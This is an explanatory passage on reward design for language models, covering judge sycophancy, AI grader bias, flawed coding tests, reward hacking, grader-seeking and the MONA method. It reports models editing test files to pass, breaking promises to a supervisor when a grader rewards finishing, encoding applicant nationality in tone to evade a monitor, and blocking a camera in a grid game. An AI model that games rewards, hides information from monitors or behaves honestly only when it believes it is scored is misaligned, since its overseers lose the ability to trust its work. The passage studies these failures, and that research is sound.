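Developers might hope to avoid the problem by giving the judge clear principles. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tried this with Anthropic's published constitution, a long statement of how its Claude models should behave. They had three smaller language models read the constitution and rank sets of responses by how well each followed it. They also scored the responses on 89 separate behaviors, such as overstating certainty or assisting with harm, and fitted a reward of the form

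$$r(y) = \sum_j w_j\,s_j(y),$$

where $s_j(y)$ is the response's score on behavior $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight that best explains the rankings.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Google's Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma was given the right instructions and still ranked responses in a way that rewarded sycophancy. An ordinary reward model trained on Gemma's rankings could have learned the same preference without anyone noticing, but here the positive weight revealed it.

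To separate sycophancy from deserved praise, the grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt, obtained a new response and checked whether the model's judgment had changed. A model that praises a good poem whatever the user thinks of it is not scored as sycophantic.

To correct the reward, Gaebler and colleagues added a penalty for sycophancy, used the new reward to choose the best response from a fixed set for each prompt, and trained the models on those choices. They then asked the trained models to rate each text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models, including on a type of text that the training had excluded. Some gap remained, partly because the sycophancy scores contained errors.

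They also fitted a version with *sign constraints*. Except for two items on political arguments, behaviors listed as desirable in the rubric could not receive negative weights, and undesirable ones could not receive positive weights. The rankings could still determine how much each behavior counted, but not reverse its direction. Dawes's random-weight models also relied on knowing in advance which direction each variable should count. For Gemma, such a constraint would probably set the weight on sycophancy to zero. This would stop rewarding sycophancy but not penalize it, so developers who want less of it than the starting model shows would need the penalty as well.

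### Approval before and after the consequences

Raters may also approve of a bad response because they can't yet see what it will lead to. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings given immediately with ratings given after the outcome. In its main setting, a chatbot advised a customer who needed a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the details of three products, but the customer could learn them only by asking.

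A larger language model played the customer and decided what to buy, if anything. It then chose the better of two conversations, either immediately or after learning how the purchase had turned out. The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons of each kind.

The researchers measured the customer's real benefit separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained on later ratings said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

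The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
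| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots and slightly preferred the worse one.

The training used simulated outcomes, which makes the method practical when real outcomes would take months or harm someone. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, as long as it does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot then can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

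A rating given afterwards is still a judgment, like a supervisor's, and it can be incomplete. People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not penalize a chatbot for wrongly talking them out of a good purchase, which is another case of the selective labels problem. The setting also suits the method because whether a purchase was suitable depends on a single fact. For advice about a career or an illness, a simulation would have to predict far more. The humans in this study also only tested the finished chatbots and did not supply the ratings used to train them.

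### AI graders

AI graders are cheaper than human raters and usually more consistent. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of comparisons, while people agreed on nearly 80%. But higher agreement can also come from shared errors, as it did with supervisors who were all influenced by the same test score. AI graders also seem to be most reliable when human raters agree, which is when AI graders are needed least. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five human raters agreed on about a quarter of the items, and an AI grader matched the humans' verdict much better when the humans agreed.

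Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, measured one kind of shared error. They had eleven language models each write a cover letter for each of 500 candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Because every model wrote for every candidate, differences in the candidates' qualifications could not explain a preference for one model's letters.

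The nine graders did very well on the usual checks. Their scores barely changed when they graded the same application again, and their rankings of the candidates correlated about .91 with one another. But they also tended to agree on which models wrote better letters, with an average rank correlation of .63 when they saw only the letters. Having Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the writer raised the score by 0.45 points on average, while having a small model that people can run on their own computers lowered it by 0.53. Averaging the graders' scores would have left much of this preference in place.

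When the graders could also see the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points, compared with a 2.25-point gap between the stronger and weaker candidates' CVs. Several graders also favored letters they had written themselves, by up to 0.22 points, though Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. These effects are small, but they can decide close cases. In the worst pairing, where the stronger candidates used a disfavored model and the weaker ones a favored model, about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places. Pagan and colleagues attribute most of the preference to style, such as how readable a letter is and how closely it follows the job advertisement.

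AI graders can also favor their own writing over people's. In a study by Xu and colleagues, cited by Pagan and colleagues, graders preferred résumés they had written to equivalent human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time. If such a preference were strong enough to outweigh a real difference in quality, developers who used the grader to choose between human and AI training examples would lose some of the human examples a model could learn most from. A model can also learn during training to produce what its grader favors (see the next section).

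### What rater models and rubrics can repair

Test theory, the branch of psychology that studies how to score exams, offers ways to clean up ratings. One is to estimate how consistent each rater is. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_k(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

where $a_k$ is close to zero for someone who clicks at random and larger for someone whose choices follow the common scores closely. Careless raters then have less influence on the reward.

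Such a model cannot detect an error that most raters share. If nine out of ten raters prefer responses that agree with the user and the tenth always picks the accurate response, the tenth will look inconsistent and be given less weight. Researchers can also discount a dissenting rater by hand. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* dropped a sixth rater who agreed with the other five less than they agreed with one another. That rater may have been careless, or may have noticed something the others missed. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks also miss raters who understand the question differently. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" would pass such a check because their choices would be consistent.

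Rubrics divide the judgment into smaller questions, such as whether a medical answer mentions a certain warning sign. Developers usually add up the points for the criteria a response meets. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead treat the criteria like exam questions. A response of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

$$P_j = F\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big),$$

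where $F$ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ is its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. The reward is the quality that best explains which criteria the response met, combined with a prior assumption that most responses are near average.

Suppose three criteria are worth one point each and have discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5. A response that meets the first two and a response that meets the last two both earn two points. The logistic curve used in the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by the total discrimination of the criteria they meet, so the first response ranks higher, with 3 against 1.5. Yazdani and colleagues use a bell-curve version, in which difficulty also affects the ranking.

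Across four datasets, a small language model's responses met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria with this method than with adding up points. The method also did about as well as adding up points when the AI judge checked only half of the criteria. The gains are modest, and each version was trained only once.

The method assumes that all criteria reflect one underlying quality and that, among responses of equal quality, meeting one criterion does not make meeting another more likely. If a judge is impressed by confident writing, confident responses will pass many criteria together, which violates the second assumption. The method would then treat confidence as quality, and could give the highest discrimination to the criteria where confidence sways the judge most.

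Rubrics protect better against a bias when they leave out its source. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with a task in which a model recommends to a person either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. They altered a growing share of the preference labels to favor the stereotypical choice. As that share grew, language models trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotypical recommendations, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little. The rubric records whether a model treats men and women differently but not which of them benefits, so training on the altered labels could not easily make the reward favor the stereotype.

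This repeats for language models what some of the same researchers found with admissions scores, and the limits are similar. A rubric does not block a bias toward a criterion it lists unless the developers notice that the criterion's weight is wrong or constrain the weight's sign. An AI grader's errors in scoring the criteria also affect the reward. If the rubric omits a behavior that tends to accompany high scores, training may increase that behavior, and the developers will have no weight for it that they could adjust.

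## Checks and later events as rewards for language models

In mathematics and programming, developers can have a program check the model's output and assign a verifiable reward, typically 1 if the final answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests and 0 if not. Tone doesn't affect this reward, whereas a human rater may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. For questions that nobody can answer yet, such as who will win an election, developers can wait for the event and reward the model according to what happened.

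Like an employee's work record, both kinds of reward can leave out important things or include irrelevant ones. Training also changes the model that the reward is measuring, a problem that employers mostly avoid.

### Events as labels

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events. They used past events, so they didn't have to wait for the outcomes. For each example, they generated a yes-or-no question about whether something would happen in the days or weeks after a cutoff date, and the model saw only news articles from before that date. Every event took place after the model's original training data ended, so it could not have remembered the answer. A separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles and recorded what happened, without seeing the forecasts.

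The model gave a probability $p$ that the event would happen. Its reward was the log score,

$$y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happened, a forecast of 90% earned −0.11, one of 50% earned −0.69 and one of 10% earned −2.30. The best strategy under this rule is to report the true probability. For events that happen 60% of the time, a forecast of 60% earns −0.67 on average and a bolder forecast of 80% earns −0.78.

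A single event is still a noisy label. The model made four forecasts for each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the four. Suppose the forecasts are 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their scores relative to the average are −0.33, −0.11, +0.08 and +0.36, so training favors the 80% forecast even if the true chance was 60%. Training on many similar events corrects this, because lower forecasts score better on the events that don't happen.

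The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions and tested it on later ones. The table gives results for 293 questions that people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. Lower is better for both, and log scores are better closer to zero.

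| Model | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | −0.721 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | −0.700 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, a model seven times larger | −0.683 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training on events | −0.574 | 0.179 | 0.104 |

The untrained model's log score was slightly worse than the −0.693 it would have earned by answering 50% to every question. Training improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. On 500 questions generated in the same way as the training questions, the trained model again beat the others on every measure. The study shows that training on events works, but because none of the other models had any special training in forecasting, it doesn't show that this works better than training on the judgments of good human forecasters.

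Forecasting avoids the usual form of the selective labels problem, because an election has a result whatever the model predicted. Some outcomes are still missing from the training data, because the researchers discarded questions that the second model could not resolve with high confidence. Turtel and colleagues describe the second model's mistakes as noise, which is right if the mistakes are random. But if the second model tended to record "no" whenever it found little news coverage, the trained model would learn to give obscure events too low a probability.

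### Correct code that fails and poor code that passes

For programming, the reward usually depends on software tests, which are hard to write, as the widely used benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows. It contains 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. For each one, a model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a change without seeing the tests. The change counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

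Three experts checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the audited problems. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so correct solutions that used another name failed. The tests were too wide in another 18.8%. In one case, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked fixes for three.

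The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model often failed, so we would expect the rate for the whole benchmark to be lower. But even if all the others are sound, 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed.

A model can pass a test that requires a name the task description doesn't mention if it remembers the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning included details from the project's release notes. Those tests partly measured whether the model had seen the project's later history, which is criterion contamination. Using such tests as rewards would train the model to recall past solutions.

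Tests can also accept bad work. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared SWE-bench's tests with expert judgment of the same code. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes written by AI models. Most of the changes had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

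The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of those, so METR divided the models' approval rates by .68 to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency. An approval rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

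The models had only one attempt each, while human programmers can usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was from 2025. Neither limitation affects the main lesson for rewards. If 60 of 100 changes pass the tests and maintainers would accept 30 of those, a reward based on the tests is the same for all 60, so training on it doesn't teach the model to favor the 30 that maintainers would accept.

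METR found few false rejections. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid change on only one. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which concentrated on problems that a strong model kept failing. A flawed test also causes no false rejection when the code is wrong anyway.

Switching from tests to maintainers would give developers a more complete but noisier criterion, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to combine some advantages of both. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an independent description of an early version, the benchmark combines hidden tests with a rubric written by a maintainer for each task. The rubric covers matters such as whether the change follows the project's conventions.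 Because the maintainer sets out these standards in advance, nobody has to decide whether to accept each change.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has stricter rubrics than the earlier version. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero. More of the criteria concern thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it in similar code that the request didn't mention. More than 20 developers each spent over 40 hours per task. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because reviewers kept finding cases that the original had overlooked.

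At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, and SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth of the eight models Cognition compared. The tasks were also larger, so the stricter criteria explain only part of these changes.

### Choosing a candidate and changing one

An employer with a slightly flawed test will hire a few of the wrong people, but the flaw can't make more of the applicants unsuitable. When developers train a model on a flawed test, they change the model so that it does whatever passes the test.

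Suppose a model attempts difficult programming problems. Honest attempts pass the tests 30% of the time, and those that pass are correct. In one attempt in 1,000, the model uses a trick that always passes without solving the problem, such as editing the test file. Its developers train the model to imitate the attempts that pass, then repeat the process. Each round multiplies the odds that an attempt uses the trick by $1/0.3$, or about 3.3. If the model doesn't get better at honest attempts, the results are as follows.

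| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the trick | Attempts that pass | Attempts that are correct | Passing attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% | 30% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 4% | 33% | 29% | 89% |
| 5 | 29% | 50% | 21% | 42% |
| 8 | 94% | 96% | 2% | 2% |

The top row shows the situation of an employer who tests applicants. Only one passing applicant in 300 would have used the trick, so a validation study would find the test nearly perfect. The bottom row has the same tests, but passing them there means almost nothing. A validity coefficient describes the people or attempts it was calculated from, and training produces attempts unlike those.

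The developers would see the pass rate rise from 30% to 96%, which would look like excellent progress. They would notice the problem only if they read the attempts or tested them with a check that was not used in training.

The example exaggerates in some respects. Models get better at honest work during training, and once honest attempts pass nearly every time, the trick has little advantage. Flawed tests are therefore most dangerous on problems too hard for the model to solve honestly. Training also can't reinforce a trick that the model never tries. Job applicants adapt to tests too, for instance by paying for coaching, but an employer doesn't put the same applicant through thousands of rounds and reinforce whatever worked.

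### Learning what the grader rewards

Reward hacking is earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. For example, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two models on programming tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to change the test files.

A model that does this may have learned only a narrow habit, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even against the wishes of the people it works for. Its behavior in training can't show which, because both lead to the same actions whenever they earn the same reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

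They made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one way of writing code and users who preferred another. For the second copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy writes code in a certain style when the grader supposedly likes that style, and $R_2$ is how often the second copy does so when the users supposedly like it, then

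$$\text{gap in favor of the grader} = R_1 - R_2.$$

The researchers needed the parties' preferences to conflict because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference often attributed it to the other parties too. They used style choices with no right answer, such as two equivalent ways of building a list.

Redwood's models were a useful test of the method. The first, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 86 percentage points in favor of the grader on short programming tasks, compared with 33 for the original model. The second, based on Kimi K2.5, had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for its original model. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than one trick.

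The main experiment used four saved copies, or *checkpoints*, from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. The checkpoints' choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

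In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the earliest and latest checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

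Before it saw any invented documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. Learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks therefore didn't make it less honest. Most of the difference between the two conditions arose because it became far more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Such a model could look trustworthy in any test where it thought that honesty earned points.

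This is good evidence that sensitivity to the grader grew during this run, but it comes from only one run and mostly from short tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and the evidence was mixed on the other two. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

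We also cannot tell from the study whether outcome rewards are worse in this respect than raters' approval. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes is the main cause, but they had no comparison run with a different kind of reward. A reward model trained on preferences is also a grader, and a language model could learn to pursue its scores in the same way.

### Rewarding steps a person can follow

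Some researchers think developers should respond by rewarding good steps instead of results. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines *process supervision* as giving the model a reward for each step, and *outcome supervision* as giving it only a total reward for the whole attempt. Process supervision can therefore penalize a solution that contains a mistake but happens to reach the right answer.

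In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using school mathematics problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often the reasoning still contained an error. In each version below, a reward model helped choose the final solution from 96 attempts.

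| Starting point | Reward during further training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | Right final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five worked examples | Score from a model trained to predict right final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Thousands of worked solutions | Right final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Thousands of worked solutions | Score from a model trained on people's labels for each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

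The top row supports the case against rewarding results, since 12.4% of right answers rested on faulty reasoning. But the third row is as good as the fourth. Once the model had been trained on thousands of solutions written by people, which is itself a form of process supervision, rewarding final answers did no visible harm to its reasoning. These estimates are rough, and the 12.4% ranges from 2% to 23% depending on whether both raters or only one had to find an error.

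The second row is more surprising. The reward model learned only from final-answer labels, yet its scores agreed better with people's labels for the steps. Perhaps sound reasoning was the easiest pattern for it to find in solutions that reached the correct answer.

The next year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, got a clearer result on harder mathematics. People labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the chance that each step was right and multiplied these chances to score the solution. For example, a solution with ten steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, would score .82, and one doubtful step would lower the score sharply.

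When choosing among many solutions to each problem, the reward model trained on step labels picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Because the two models had learned from different solutions, the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed, and step labels again gave better results.

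However, Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions. They used their reward models to choose among existing solutions, as an employer chooses among applicants. The results show that step labels make a better selection test, but they do not show that a model trained to earn high scores for its steps would keep reasoning well.

### Approving plans without rewarding their results

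Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make the strongest case for approval, and they did test it in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. At step $i$, the model learns to maximize

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. An early action that corrupts a later measurement can therefore pay off. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

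$$r_i + a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is how useful the overseer expects the action to be, judged before anyone sees the result. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that will pay off later, even if the overseer would never have noticed it.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned points for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and code that did little more than pass them. Its rewards rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards and wrote better code.

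In the second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from its own summary whether to approve the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, but whether the applicant's income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

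With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, whose loan it should approve, the model wrote a neutral summary. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that the narrow margin "needs careful consideration". The monitor didn't penalize the summaries, yet the decisions were more accurate than they could have been without the nationality. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible with the permitted information, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

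The third experiment was a simple grid game in which the model was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. A model that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both. The more future steps the training took into account, the more often this happened. Approval didn't have to be very accurate, because even when the researchers added a lot of random noise to it, they could find a planning horizon that gave good results without the model blocking the camera.

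One version of the loan experiment used results to improve the approval, which depended on whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision from each summary. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues therefore disagree with Liang and colleagues, who trained chatbots on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can reduce sycophancy, which takes only one step, but argue that it also rewards plans that work for reasons nobody understands. For systems much more capable than people, they would rather judge each step by foresight and address sycophancy another way.

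The two sets of experiments are compatible. In Liang and colleagues' shop, the chatbot could not change the facts about a television that determined whether the purchase was suitable. In the loan experiment, the result depended on a summary that the model wrote. Rewarding results is riskier when the model can influence the results or how they are measured.

MONA makes a system less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves that made sense at the time would have discouraged it. Go has a perfect measure of success, so rewarding wins is safe there. Where the measure has flaws, a strategy that nobody understands could be either a real discovery or a way of exploiting those flaws. The researchers don't recommend MONA for the systems of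 2025, for which they think better monitoring is enough.

Approval also brings back the evaluator's errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that reward models used to judge steps inherit "the same gameability and opacity" that automatic checks had removed from final results. It proposes checking steps automatically too, by testing whether each piece of a program receives and returns the right type of data. This needs no human labels, but a step can pass such a check and still be a bad idea. For tasks such as using a computer, it is often unclear whether a single action was right, and some researchers estimate this from how the task turned out. The approval then depends on results again, as it did in the version of the loan experiment that failed.

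Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can still reward a model for persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. The model can also cheat within a single step. In the programming experiment, for example, it could have written code that listed the expected answers to its own tests.

More important for the comparison with hiring, their experiments hardly tested an overseer with mistaken beliefs. Approval was sometimes incomplete or noisy but rarely wrong in a consistent direction. The exception was an accident in which the loan monitor rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them. This made little difference, probably because the model already tended not to mention nationality. An overseer who wrongly believed that nationality should count would presumably approve summaries that emphasized it, and a model trained on that approval would learn to write them, much as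 a model of a recruiter learns her consistent errors.

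## What an outcome-based label or reward has to satisfy

Rewarding approval can teach a model its overseer's mistaken beliefs, but outcomes have faults too, so developers who train on outcomes must check them. The mechanisms described so far suggest eight requirements, each with a measurement that shows whether a label meets it.

| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A stated ultimate goal | Imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly, and list what would still be wrong |
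| Coverage of the goal's parts | Compare the model's scores with a separate measure of each part |
| A label produced independently of the model being scored | Get some labels from people who don't know what the model did, and compare |
| Known reliability | Have someone else label a sample of the same cases |
| A plan for cases with no outcome | Count missing outcomes separately for each decision the model can make, and follow up a random sample |
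| An acceptable delay | Compare the time outcomes take to arrive with the time between new versions of the model |
| Enough outcomes | Compare the standard error with the smallest difference that would change a decision |
| A second measure, never used in training | Track whether both measures rise together as training goes on |

The imaginary perfect model is part of a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends for finding hidden problems with a label. If help were allocated by perfect forecasts of health-care costs, for example, sick people who rarely see a doctor would still get too little. The paper also separates the *prediction model*, which forecasts the label, from the *measurement model*, a set of assumptions about how the label relates to the goal. Held-out data can test only the prediction model, because no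 data set records the goal itself. Developers who never think about measurement are still using a measurement model, one that assumes the label and the goal are the same.

They suggest checking coverage by training a model on one measure and testing it against others that experts consider relevant. If a hiring model trained on sales predicts sales well but doesn't predict customer complaints, the firm knows that its label leaves something out.

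Independence is hard to achieve when a model helps to create its own labels. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) point out that data on users' behavior in recruitment systems mix the effects of exposure, preference and qualification. A job seeker can't click on a job ad that the platform never showed her, so a model trained on clicks partly learns the platform's earlier rankings.

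For reliability, Caban (2026) proposes in *Measurement Without Validity* that agreement between raters, corrected for chance, be at least .67 for exploratory work, .70 for scoring safety or bias, and .80 for scores that decide whether a system is released. If the scales are comparable, a single supervisor's rating, with a reliability of .52 or .65, would fall short of all three minimums, while the average of four supervisors' ratings would meet them all. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement. He chose the 55 to illustrate particular problems, so the share may differ in the wider literature.

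When outcomes take a long time to arrive, they come from a model that nobody uses any more. For example, if developers release a new version every month and outcomes take six months, each outcome is for a model about six versions old.

### Many biased judgments or a few outcomes

Suppose a developer wants to know the average value of one *policy*, meaning one version of a system and the way it acts. Judges overrate the policy by $b$ points on average, and their scores have a standard deviation of $s$. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ judgments is

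$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

The average of 10,000 judgments with a bias of .3 and a standard deviation of 1 has an expected squared error of .0901, nearly all of it from bias. A million judgments would still leave about .09. Outcomes are often noisier, but if they have a standard deviation of 2 and no bias, the average of $m$ outcomes has an expected squared error of $4/m$, which drops below .0901 at 45 cases.

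The comparison reverses if the judges are less biased. The table shows how many outcomes it takes to match 10,000 judgments.

| Bias of the judgments | Squared error of 10,000 judgments | Outcomes needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| .30 | .0901 | about 45 |
| .10 | .0101 | about 400 |
| .05 | .0026 | about 1,500 |
| .02 | .0005 | about 8,000 |
| 0 | .0001 | about 40,000 |

Outcomes also lose their advantage if they are biased themselves. If their bias is .2, the developer needs 80 outcomes to beat the judges in the top row. If it is just over .3, no number of outcomes is enough.

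Judgments do much better when the developer only wants to know which of two policies is better and the judges overrate both equally. The bias then cancels, and it would take about 40,000 outcomes for each policy to match 10,000 judgments of each. But if the judges overrate one policy by .3 and the other by .1, about 200 outcomes for each would match the same judgments. Training on judgments tends to create this unequal bias because it moves the model toward whatever judges overrate. Judges who compare two untrained models fairly may therefore be poor at comparing a trained model with the same model before training.

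Training a model on outcomes takes far more than 45 cases, because the model has to learn what works for many kinds of case. If it needs 45 cases for each of 100 kinds, it needs 4,500 in total.

Choosing the best of many versions using small samples also overstates how good the winner is. With 45 outcomes, the standard error is .30 points. If developers test 100 equally good versions on 45 new cases each and keep the one with the best result, it will look about .75 points better than it is. By choosing this way, they optimize for the second measure even though they never trained on it. They should test the winner on fresh cases before relying on the result.

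### Correcting judgments with a sample of outcomes

A developer who has many judgments and a few outcomes can use both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method for scientists with many machine predictions and few real measurements, and the same arithmetic works for human judgments. It takes the average judgment $f$ over a large pool of $N$ cases and subtracts the judges' average error in a sample of $n$ cases with known outcomes $Y$:

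$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big).$$

If judges give the pool an average of 3.8, and overrate the sampled cases by .3, the corrected estimate is 3.5. Its squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N},$$

where the variance on the left is that of the judges' errors and the one on the right is that of their judgments. The correction therefore helps most when judges make errors of similar size on every case.

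*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by multiplying the judgments by a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the judgments, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The table shows the squared errors in the running example, with 10,000 judgments and 100 outcomes.

| Correlation between judgment and outcome | Outcomes alone | Original correction | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
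| .10 | .040 | .046 | .040 |
| .30 | .040 | .038 | .036 |
| .60 | .040 | .026 | .026 |

All of these are better than the .09 from judgments alone. But judgments can't replace outcomes unless they predict them well. If the judgments have a validity of .30, which is respectable in personnel selection, adding 10,000 of them to 100 outcomes is only as useful as having about 110 outcomes. At .60, it is as useful as having just over 150.

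*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many outcomes to collect. To get a standard error of .1 in this example, a developer needs 400 outcomes when using outcomes alone, or 263 with the original correction at a correlation of .60. If the developer treated the judgments as outcomes, a much smaller sample would seem sufficient.

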